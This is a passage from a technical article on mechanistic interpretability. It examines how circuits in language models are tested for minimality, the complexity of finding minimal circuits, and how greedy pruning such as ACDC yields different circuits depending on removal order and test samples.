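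The caption of the main results table also wrongly states that a tick means the null hypothesis is rejected, when it means that the circuit passed. For minimality, a rejection would mean that the ticked circuits, including the two compiled ones, have unnecessary edges, but the text says that these pass. Another test in the table, of whether anything relevant is left after removing the circuit, confirms the mistake. The Induction circuit has a tick for that test with a p-value of 0.669, which is far too high for a rejection.

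### Removing the weakest edges together

A failed test only shows that at least one edge is unnecessary. To see how many they could remove, Shi and colleagues ranked each circuit's edges by δ and removed them cumulatively, starting with the smallest δ. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

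Removing the edges all at once gives stronger evidence than the test itself, because it measures their combined effect. The result is also easier to interpret, since a reader can see directly how much faithfulness the Greater-Than circuit loses when half of it is removed. The Greater-Than circuit tested was already a simplified version of the one its discoverers proposed.

The IOI curve is less regular because removing another edge sometimes improves faithfulness. Shi and colleagues give the Negative Name Movers as an example of a mechanism that causes this. When the circuit scores below the full model, removing a component that opposes the right answer can bring the circuit's score closer to the model's.

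They could also remove a few edges from the Docstring circuit without harm, even though the main text calls it minimal. They explain that the irrelevant edges in that small network have almost no effect, so even an edge with a very small effect can have a larger one than they do. The first row of the table of invented edges shows this situation.

### Whole circuits against random sets

Many papers compare a whole circuit with random sets of edges of the same size, but this doesn't test whether each edge in the circuit is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets. The paper separately measures "minimality" as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit contains, but a small circuit can still contain useless edges.

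*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, uses random sets of edges to test necessity. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model studied, while removing other sets of 20 edges did not cause comparable damage. This is good evidence that the 20 edges matter as a group. It is little evidence that each one matters, because removing ten essential edges and ten useless ones would also do far more damage than removing 20 random edges.

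Shi and colleagues found that, for all four circuits from trained networks, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. Two of these circuits, IOI and Greater-Than, still failed the minimality test.

They also found that removing more of the model does not always do more damage. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the entire model's activations with those from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement activations come from an altered sentence.

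### Two parallel edges

The comparison with irrelevant edges removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so it has the same blind spot as the single-removal test. If a circuit contains two parallel edges that do the same job, as H1 and H2 do in the toy model, removing either one changes nothing on any sentence, so its δ is 0. The test counts a win only when an edge's δ is larger than that of the irrelevant edge it is compared with, so neither edge can win any of the 1,000 draws. The test therefore classifies both edges as unnecessary, although the circuit needs one of them.

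A circuit with only one of the two edges would pass, so the test favours the smaller circuit, whereas Wang's criterion accepts both edges. Shi and colleagues chose not to search over sets of removed components, which limits the computation their test needs but means that it can't distinguish a redundant edge from an idle one.

Partial redundancy is harder to spot. If removing an edge would lower the score by 0.30 on its own, but another edge makes up for 70% of that loss, the measured drop is only 0.09. The edge would easily pass the minimality test in a network where removing irrelevant edges changes the score by 0.001, but it would fail in one where removing many of them changes it by 0.20.

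Removing edges cumulatively exposes a parallel pair. Both edges have a δ of 0, so they are removed early. Faithfulness doesn't change when the first is removed, but it collapses when the second is. In the Greater-Than circuit, faithfulness doesn't collapse as the first half of the edges is removed, so that half doesn't include every copy of anything the circuit relies on.

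## Four strengths of minimality and the cost of each

Shi and colleagues found that they could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges together with little loss of faithfulness. Describing a result like this precisely requires definitions that distinguish circuits from which no single component can be removed from those from which no group of components can be removed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives four definitions of minimality, from weak to strong. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced the weakest and studied how much computation it takes to find circuits that satisfy it or either of the two strongest.

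All four definitions start from a faithfulness condition with a yes-or-no answer, such as "the circuit's score is within 0.5 of the model's". They call a component a breaking point if removing it alone makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. A faithful circuit C is

- *quasi-minimal* if at least one of its components is a breaking point,
- *locally minimal* if every one of its components is a breaking point,
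- *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of C is faithful,
- *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* words the third definition more loosely, requiring that C become unfaithful when any subset other than C itself is removed. Taken literally, this would rule out every circuit, because the empty set is such a subset and removing nothing leaves C faithful. The paper's proofs use the version given here.

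Each definition implies the weaker ones as long as the empty circuit is unfaithful. A cardinally minimal circuit can't contain a smaller faithful circuit, so it is subset-minimal. Every component of a subset-minimal circuit is a breaking point, because removing one that wasn't would leave a faithful proper subset. Subset-minimality compares C only with the circuits inside it, while cardinal minimality compares C with every other circuit in the model.

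### A network with six nodes

The paper separates the definitions with a small network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six nodes compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Anything XORed with itself gives 0, and XORing with 0 changes nothing. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing a node means setting it to 0, and a circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x₂ for every combination of inputs.

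| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six nodes | yes | no | no | no |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | yes | yes | no | no |
| v₂, v₄ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| v₁ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ changes the output to 0. It isn't locally minimal because v₆ is always 0, so removing it doesn't change the output.

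In the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing v₁ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₁ = 0, and removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, so all three nodes are breaking points. But v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, like the −1 and +1 in the earlier toy example. Removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself.

The circuit {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither node can do this alone, so no proper subset is faithful. The circuit still has twice as many nodes as {v₁} and shares no nodes with it.

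The paper mistakenly gives the five nodes without v₆ as its example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. That circuit is locally minimal. For instance, removing v₂ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, and removing v₄ leaves x₁. Showing the difference between quasi-minimality and local minimality requires all six nodes.

The network is small enough to check all 64 subsets of its nodes. Sixteen are faithful, and all sixteen are quasi-minimal. Eight of them are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal, and one is cardinally minimal. Even in a network this small, a search that stopped at a subset-minimal circuit would miss the smallest one four times in five, if it were equally likely to find each of the five.

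A locally minimal circuit can also be larger than necessary by any margin. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves this with a circuit made of one unit that outputs the right answer and any number of pairs of units whose outputs cancel. With 50 pairs, the circuit has 101 units, and removing any one of them breaks it, although the first unit alone would give the right answer.

### When adding a component breaks a circuit

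In the six-node network, {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not, so adding a node can destroy faithfulness. A faithfulness condition is *monotonic* if this never happens, which means that whenever C is faithful, every larger circuit that contains C is faithful too. Under a monotonic condition, local and subset minimality are the same thing:

Suppose C is locally minimal but has a faithful proper subset C′, and let v be a component of C that is not in C′. Then C without v contains C′, so it is faithful by monotonicity, which contradicts local minimality.

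The other direction holds under any condition, as shown above.

The condition would be monotonic if every component either raised the task metric F or left it unchanged. Adding components to a faithful circuit could then raise its score towards F(M) but never past it. The toy model with heads A, H1 and H2 has this property, and its circuits {A, H1} and {A, H2} are each both locally minimal and subset-minimal. Redundancy therefore leaves a model with several minimal circuits, but it does not by itself make local minimality differ from subset-minimality, whereas components that oppose each other can.

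The Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10, are such components. Wang and colleagues' minimality table gives F for the circuit with neither head, one, or both. Here are the gaps between those values and the full model's F of 3.56, judged with a tolerance of 0.45.

| Negative heads in the circuit | F | Gap to the model | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4.07 | 0.51 | no |
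| 10.7 only | 3.13 | 0.43 | yes |
| 11.10 only | 3.27 | 0.29 | yes |
| both | 2.62 or 3.10 | 0.94 or 0.46 | no |

Adding the second Negative head to a faithful circuit makes it unfaithful, whichever of the two values that Wang and colleagues report for the full circuit is used. The tolerance was chosen to show this, but the naïve 13-head circuit gives a similar result over a wider range of tolerances. Its gap is 0.1, and the 26-head circuit that contains it has a gap of 0.46, so at any tolerance in between, only the smaller circuit is faithful.

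Penalising only circuits that score too low does not fix this. With a minimum score of 3.11, the circuit with head 10.7 alone passes at 3.13, but adding head 11.10 lowers its score below the minimum.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a faithfulness condition that is monotonic by construction. It requires the circuit to match the model for all values that the components outside it can take within the range they reach on some set of inputs, rather than for one fixed ablation value. That set must include the inputs used to test the circuit. If a component c is added to a faithful circuit, c takes its real value on the current input. The smaller circuit already matched the model with c at that value and the other outside components at any allowed values, so the larger circuit is also faithful.

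The argument also requires that the allowed activations can be mixed freely. If a head in layer 3 produces a certain output on one input, and a head in layer 5 produces a certain output on another, then the combination of those outputs must also be allowed. In a real network the later head often depends on the earlier one, so many of these combinations would never occur. The proof applies only if the tests include them, which means the circuit must also handle combinations that never occur in the model.

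Under this condition, a researcher can't leave out a strong opposing head. If the allowed range includes cases where head 10.7 subtracts its usual 0.9 or so and cases where it subtracts almost nothing, a circuit without that head would have to match the model in both. The model's outputs in the two cases differ by about 0.9, so, rounding aside, the circuit's output can't be within 0.45 of both, and a tighter tolerance clearly rules it out. The condition is strict, but that seems right for a head that the intact model uses.

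### How many checks each search needs

The computation needed to find a minimal circuit depends on the number of faithfulness checks on candidate circuits, which differs greatly across the four definitions.

Adolfi and colleagues find quasi-minimal circuits by binary search. The search puts the components in some order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search removes more components, and if not, it restores some. It keeps track of a number of removals that leaves the circuit faithful and a larger number that doesn't, and each check halves the distance between them. When the two numbers differ by one, the component between them is a breaking point, meaning that removing it makes the circuit unfaithful. This works without monotonicity because the full model is faithful and the empty circuit is not, so at least one breaking point must exist.

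In the six-node network, with v₁ first in the order, the search removes v₁, v₂ and v₃, which breaks the circuit. It then removes only v₁, which also breaks it. After two checks, it returns the entire network with v₁ marked as a breaking point. This result is correct, but we learn almost nothing from it about the other five nodes.

A greedy pass goes through the components one by one and deletes each if the circuit stays faithful without it. If the condition is monotonic, one pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit, because a component needed in a larger circuit is still needed in a smaller one. Without monotonicity, the result may not even be locally minimal. Suppose A adds 3.0 to the score, P adds 0.4 and N subtracts 0.3, so the model scores 3.1, and a circuit is faithful if its score is within 0.35 of the model's. A pass in the order A, P, N keeps A and P, because deleting either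 one changes the score by more than 0.35. It then deletes N, which leaves a circuit that scores 3.4. P could now be deleted too, because A alone scores 3.0, but the pass has already checked P and doesn't return to it.

| Step | Score without the component | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try removing P | 2.7 | 0.4 | keep P |
| Try removing N | 3.4 | 0.3 | remove N |
| Try removing A | 0.4 | 2.7 | keep A |
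| Second pass: try removing P | 3.0 | 0.1 | remove P |

P was needed only to offset N. Once N is removed, P can be removed too, but a single pass does not revisit it. Ensuring local minimality requires repeating the pass until it removes nothing.

The next table shows the number of checks for a graph with 10,000 edges, and the time they would take at one second each.

| Search | Kind of circuit | Checks for n components | Checks for 10,000 | Time |
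|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | 14 | 14 seconds |
| One greedy pass | subset-minimal if the condition is monotonic | n | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Repeated passes | locally minimal | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 50 million | 1.6 years |
| Every subset | cardinally minimal | 2ⁿ | a number with 3,011 digits | – |

Starting from 10,000 edges, repeated passes need at most about 50 million checks, half the commonly quoted n², because the passes get shorter as edges are removed. Reaching that maximum requires every pass to remove exactly one edge. A search that finishes after three passes needs at most 30,000 checks, so the worst case is a poor guide to a typical run.

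If the condition isn't monotonic, none of the searches guarantees subset-minimality except trying every subset. Even verifying that a given circuit is subset-minimal can be infeasible. A circuit with 50 edges has about 10¹⁵ subsets, and a researcher must rule out all of them to be certain.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues show that, for the general problem of finding the smallest faithful circuit, there is probably no cleverer method than trying every subset. They consider multi-layer perceptrons, treat each neuron as a component, and replace everything outside the circuit with zeros. They count a circuit as faithful if it gives exactly the model's output, either on one given input or on every possible input.

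| Task | One given input | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | unknown | unknown |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | unknown |
| Count the faithful circuits of at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |

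A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the time needed to solve it grows moderately with the size of the network. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is quick to check, but almost all computer scientists believe that no algorithm can find answers quickly in every case. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one. #P is the class of corresponding counting problems. Σ₂ᵖ is a class above NP. It fits the case where a circuit must work on all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit can require searching for an input on which it fails.

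Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate the NP-complete versions into satisfiability problems, which existing solvers often handle well despite poor worst-case performance. No efficient translation of this kind is expected for the smallest-circuit problem over all inputs.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either. The hardness results rule out an efficient algorithm that always comes within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed percentage, of the smallest size. The problem is no easier for shallow networks. A small circuit isn't easy to find either. Among 10,000 components there are about 167 billion sets of three, and the results imply that, in general, the exponent in the search time has to grow with the size of the circuit. All of these results assume standard conjectures in complexity theory.

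The two entries for subset-minimal circuits of any size are unknown. For a monotonic condition and one input, a greedy pass of n checks would solve the problem, and each check is one run of the network. The difficulty can therefore only come from cases where adding a neuron breaks the circuit.

The problem is harder in neuroscience, where networks can have loops, so a neuron's state can depend on its own earlier state. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) shows that finding a minimal or smallest set of neurons that still produces a behaviour in such networks is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than anything in the table above. This is because determining whether the output neuron ever fires is already that hard. A transformer's graph has no loops, and checking a circuit on one sentence takes one run, so this result doesn't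 carry over.

These worst-case results describe how the required computation grows across all possible networks. They don't rule out that the smallest IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is easy to find, or that trained networks have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but interpret the available experiments as evidence against it. The results are still relevant to searches for circuits of individual neurons in language models, because transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons.

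They also use their results to interpret the pruning algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, which removes components one at a time when doing so causes little damage. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They say this is why automatically found circuits can look good and still contain many parts that do nothing. That explanation sounds right for this algorithm, but it can't fully explain the failures that Shi and colleagues report, since Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand.

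### What certified circuits cost in practice

The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* use image networks with 8 to 72 components. For each batch of three images, they run a greedy search for a circuit whose output stays within a tolerance of the model's. One version of the search checks this on the images themselves. The other uses a verification program to prove that the tolerance holds for every version of those images with each pixel changed by up to a small amount. Both versions set everything outside the circuit to zero.

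| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, checked on images | Circuit size, proved | Time, checked on images | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

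Most circuits that matched the model on the images did not match it throughout the small region around those images. The share that did match was 19% for digits, 28% for traffic signs, 47% for objects and 9.5% for the taxiing network. The proved circuits match the model everywhere in the region because the search deletes a component only after proving that the remaining circuit still matches. They needed only one to three more components on average than the circuits that matched on the images.

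The checks are slow. On the digits network, checking 31 components took 612 seconds, or about 20 seconds per check. At that rate, a single pass over 10,000 edges would take more than two days, and repeated passes would take about 32 years in the worst case. Each check would also take longer on a larger network, and according to the paper, current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art models.

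Circuit size depended heavily on the faithfulness condition. For the digits network, tolerances of 0.5, 2 and 3 gave proved circuits of 22.0, 15.8 and 12.3 neurons. When the search allowed each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Changing the output measure had a similar effect. Keeping at least half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up took 12.0 neurons, while keeping all ten outputs within 4 of the model's took 28.1. The size of a minimal circuit means little without its faithfulness condition, so reports should state both.

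A separate experiment compared the searches on 50 digit images under the monotonic condition, which covers altered images and altered activations together. The binary search was fastest but returned the largest circuits, while the greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones. The slowest method used blocking sets (sets whose joint removal destroys the behaviour) of up to three neurons to calculate a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly this size, which proves that it was cardinally minimal. The network has only 31 neurons, though, and exhaustive methods become infeasible on networks not much larger.

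### Where published claims of minimality fall

"Minimal" sometimes just means small, but a small circuit need not meet any of the four definitions, and a circuit that meets one need not be small. For example, the digits circuit of 28.8 neurons came from a search that deletes whatever it can, yet it is nearly the whole network.

Wang and colleagues' criterion is not on this scale because it doesn't mention faithfulness. For faithful circuits, it is weaker than local minimality if we ignore how large a change must be. Any breaking point passes with no other components removed first. The circuit made of two complete copies of the same machinery also passes, even though it has no breaking point and so is not even quasi-minimal. The six-node network is quasi-minimal but fails the criterion because v₆ never matters.

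Shi and colleagues' test comes closest to local minimality, but it uses no tolerance, so an edge can pass even if the circuit would remain faithful without it. They also remove edges cumulatively, starting with those that have the smallest individual effects. If the Greater-Than circuit still counts as faithful after losing half of its edges, it is not subset-minimal. An early drop in faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is subset-minimal, because the ranking gives only one sequence of subsets. Two edges that cancel each other but have large individual effects would remain in the circuit until near the end.

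Strong claims are possible when there are few enough candidates to test them all. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of his 12 neurons, which is enough to find every subset-minimal group among those 12 for each question, but not in the rest of the network. He and colleagues claim cardinal minimality when they report that three heads carry the answer in GPT-2 small and no pair does. The model has 144 heads and so only 10,296 pairs. Ruling out every pair and every single head would establish the claim, but only for the one sentence pair and one replacement method they used.

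## Why the order of removal decides which minimal circuit is found

If two components can do the same job, a greedy pass deletes the one it reaches first and then has to keep the other. The toy model with heads A, H1 and H2 shows this when a circuit counts as faithful only if F stays at 4.

| Order | First check | Second check | Third check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, A | F without H1 is 4, delete | F without H2 is 0, keep | F without A is 0, keep | A, H2 |
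| H2, H1, A | F without H2 is 4, delete | F without H1 is 0, keep | F without A is 0, keep | A, H1 |

Both circuits are minimal in all four senses, because no single head scores 4. They share one of the three heads that appear in either circuit. Neither run makes a mistake, but neither shows that the other circuit exists. A researcher who sees only the first run would group H1 with the heads that do nothing.

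The number of minimal circuits grows quickly with the number of jobs that more than one head can do. Suppose a task consists of five jobs, and each job has its own pair of interchangeable heads. A minimal circuit takes one head from each pair, so there are 2⁵ = 32 minimal circuits, each with five heads. With three heads per job there would be 3⁵ = 243. Two of the 32 circuits, picked independently at random, share 2.5 heads on average, and no head belongs to all 32.

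Circuits overlap even less in their edges than in their heads. If the jobs form a chain, two circuits share an edge between neighbouring jobs only if they use the same head at each end, which has a probability of 1/4. On average, they therefore share one of the four edges between jobs and half of their heads. All 32 circuits still carry out the same five steps.

As the search is repeated, the circuits it finds have fewer heads in common. The expected number of heads that n random circuits all share is 5 × 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.6 for four circuits and 0.01 for ten. So the circuits from many runs may have no head in common even if every run found the same steps.

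### How ACDC prunes a network

The best-known greedy search for circuits is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, which Conmy and colleagues introduced. The user supplies a set of task sentences, a corrupted version of each sentence that lacks the task information, and a threshold τ. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works back from the output:

1. It takes a node, beginning with the output, and goes through the edges that enter it.
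2. It replaces the value on one edge with the value from the corrupted sentence. The edges it has already deleted stay corrupted.
3. It runs the network and measures the KL divergence between the intact model's output and the pruned network's output.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, it deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.
5. After the last incoming edge, it moves to the next node back, until it reaches the input.

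In symbols, with G for the full model and H for the current circuit, ACDC deletes edge e if

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ.

ACDC checks each edge once. After it has deleted every edge that leaves a head, that head can't affect the output, so corrupting the head's incoming edges changes nothing and ACDC deletes them too. In one run on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

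ACDC lets the user choose the order in which it visits the edges entering a node. Conmy and colleagues visited later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. For the induction task, in a two-layer model with 305 edges, they got better circuits by visiting the heads in each layer in increasing order instead. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so a circuit that depends on it is partly arbitrary.

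Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on a small model with deliberate redundancy. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP layer combines their outputs x and y as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off. ACDC deleted the edge from the head it visited first and kept the other, as in the toy example.

A method that ranks heads by gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change in each head's output, found neither head. When both heads are on, 1 − x − y is −1, where ReLU is flat, so a tiny change in either head's output has no effect. Conmy and colleagues say that such cases have many easy fixes but that explaining real language models should take priority.

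### Small losses that add up

ACDC's threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. The ten heads each add 0.4 to the logit difference, so F starts at 4. If the threshold allows any deletion that lowers F by less than 0.5, ACDC deletes all ten heads one at a time, because each deletion lowers F by only 0.4, and F ends at 0.

Real runs accumulate losses too. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with two thresholds on the docstring task, in a model with 1,377 edges.

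| | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.095 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges kept | 258 | 34 |
| Final divergence from the model | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Final divergence divided by τ | 66 | 13 |
| Logit difference (full model: 0.48) | 0.58 | −1.7 |

On average, the 34-edge circuit scores a wrong name higher than the right one. The 37-edge circuit that researchers had described by hand did about as badly, at −1.6.

τ limits how much divergence each removal can add, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* states it as a limit on the pruned circuit's total divergence. The thresholds in that study lie between 0.00025 and 0.0016, but the circuits chosen at those thresholds diverge from the model by 0.24 to 0.50, which is 150 to 1,150 times as much. A limit on the total would have stopped the search long before that, so the results fit the per-step rule that Conmy and colleagues give.

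Limiting the total loss prevents the collapse, but the result still depends on the order. With a total limit of 0.5, the pass deletes the first of the ten heads, which lowers F by 0.4 to 3.6. It keeps the other nine because deleting a second head would bring the total loss to 0.8. The order decides which head is missing, so there are ten possible circuits, all locally minimal. With a limit of 2.0, the pass deletes five heads, and there are 252 possible circuits. This happens without any redundancy, since each head contributes independently.

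Order can also change the size of the circuit. Suppose three heads contribute 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, every other head contributes far more, and the deleted heads may contribute at most 0.5 in total. A pass that starts with the 0.4 head deletes only that head, whereas a pass that starts with the two 0.2 heads deletes both. Visiting components from smallest to largest effect would find the smaller circuit here, but it doesn't determine which of H1 and H2 to visit first, because both have zero effect.

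Using the logit difference instead of the KL divergence adds another kind of order dependence. Conmy and colleagues tried an early version of ACDC on the logit difference for IOI. The circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run, while the full model scores 3.55. Suppose the search deletes a head when doing so brings the score closer to the model's, and that a particular head contributes 1.0. If the circuit scores 5.0, deleting the head lowers the score to 4.0, which is closer to 3.55, so the search deletes it. If the circuit scores 3.0, deleting the head moves the score further away, so the search keeps it. Whether the search keeps the head therefore depends on which edges it deleted earlier.

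### Shuffling the heads

To test how much removal order matters in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI repeatedly with the same threshold (τ = 0.00398) and layer order, but shuffled the order of the heads within each layer. They did this with corrupted sentences, as in the original method, and again with deleted edges set to zero.

| | Corrupted sentences | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 353 | 2,195 |
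| Edges in every circuit | 174 | 302 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 608 | 6,951 |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.5% |

With corrupted sentences, about half of a typical circuit stayed in under every removal order, and the rest depended on the arbitrary choice of order. With zero ablation, only about a seventh stayed in under every order. The circuits also lost around a tenth of the model's accuracy, so some of the variation may come from runs that removed components they should have kept, rather than from equally good alternatives.

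A search without any removal order isn't stable either. Chen and colleagues tested EAP, a method that estimates the importance of all edges at once from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When they changed only the names in the IOI sentences, which should make no difference to how the task works, EAP found different circuits, and the differences grew as it kept more edges. These circuits did relatively poorly on the task, so the differences are better evidence about EAP than about GPT-2.

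### Circuits built to differ

Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits that share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges that appear in either. That is about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share. The researchers deliberately penalised overlap, which accounts for much of the difference between the circuits, since two runs that differed only in their random starting point shared 18.5%.

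Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. Without the penalty, the circuits averaged 987 edges and had 20 in common. With the penalty, they averaged 929 and had 11 in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

Their other results suggest that the circuits share a core, at least for IOI as a whole. The researchers intersected the edge sets of their circuits, and when 11 edges were left, those edges alone still gave the right name in over 90% of sentences. They found the three-edge IOI circuit among those 11. Deleting the three edges from the other IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing between two names. When the researchers excluded those edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

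Chen and colleagues answer this by splitting IOI into two tasks according to which of the two names comes first. For each half, they found sparse circuits that worked well without the three edges. But each half is easier than the whole task. If the repeated name always comes first in the opening clause, the answer is always the second name, so a circuit can succeed by copying the name in that position without detecting which name occurs twice.

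The removal results also suggest that neither of the two low-overlap circuits can fully replace the other. Deleting either one from the model leaves almost all of the other in place, since they share only 96 edges, yet accuracy falls to about 46%. Either the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or other remaining edges interfere with the surviving circuit when they are active. The toy circuits {A, H1} and {A, H2} behave the same way. If A and H1 are deleted, nothing reads the mark that H2 writes, so F is 0.

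### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why several circuits with low overlap should exist. It uses a counting argument, in which the number of possible edge sets grows so fast with network size that some must produce nearly the same output. The ten equal heads are a small example, since all 252 ways of choosing five give a logit difference of 2.0.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

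- Edges add their contributions to the residual stream, and there are no normalisation layers.
- On the task sentences, the output depends approximately linearly on which edges the circuit keeps.
- The model's preferred token leads every other by at least γ, and pruning changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2.
- Two edge sets with low overlap exist whose contributions to the output match to within δ.

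Both circuits therefore give the same answers as the model. If the preferred token leads by 3 and no logit moves by more than 1, that token's logit can fall by at most 1 and any other can rise by at most 1, so the preferred token still leads by at least 1.

This step is correct, but the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. The third assumption already requires a pruned circuit to stay close to the model, and the fourth requires that two suitable edge sets exist. The counting argument in the appendix is supposed to establish the fourth, but it shows only that two circuits must resemble each other, not that they resemble the model. Two sets of irrelevant edges also produce matching outputs, and both fail the task.

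The counting argument also covers only a limited number of sentences. It allows one edge for each head and MLP layer, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. Recording the logits of the two names at 100 levels each gives 10⁴ possible results per sentence, so twelve sentences give 10⁴⁸ combinations, more than there are circuits. The argument then no longer guarantees that two circuits give the same results. A graph with more edges raises the limit on sentences, while finer levels lower it. The theorem makes low-overlap circuits plausible, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

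### Different samples of the same task

The choice of test sentences can also change the result of a greedy search. If two edges can substitute for each other, or if an edge's effect is close to τ, a slightly different sample can reverse the decision to remove or keep an edge, and every later edge is then tested in a different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that differ for this reason also function differently.

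The researchers used a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a target word, ten filler words, and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. They drew the words from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC 75 times, using three fresh samples for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models. The next table gives the average overlap between two circuits, measured as the share of edges in either circuit that belong to both.

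| Model | Edges in the graph | Same band, different sample | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Most of the difference between the circuits came from drawing a new sample of words, even when the words were equally common. Changing word frequency made the circuits slightly more different. In the largest model, the circuits from two searches on samples from the same frequency band shared well under half of their edges.

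To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers separated the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, from those it selected in only one. The single-condition edges scored 0% by themselves but improved performance when added to the universal core. If they were specialised, they should have helped mainly on the band where ACDC found them. The researchers therefore divided the average gain on the other bands by the gain on the edges' own band, so that 100% would mean no specialisation. The ratio was between 81% and 97% across the five models. Adding the same number of random edges gave a gain of only 1–3%.

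Only 1–2% of the single-condition edges turned up in all three samples, compared with 57–82% of the universal core. In the four larger models, the edges that most conditions shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. One would expect these results from a fixed set of important edges plus a large pool of minor ones that can replace one another.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attributed this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Their subject–verb agreement task fits this explanation, since the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger in that task and the advantage was mostly reversed.

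To check that their test could detect functional differences between circuits, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, and confirmed by ablation that each rule used different components. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. When the test finds no functional difference on the copying task, that is therefore good evidence that circuits with different edges have the same function, at least at the level of whole heads and MLP layers.

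### Every circuit in a very small network

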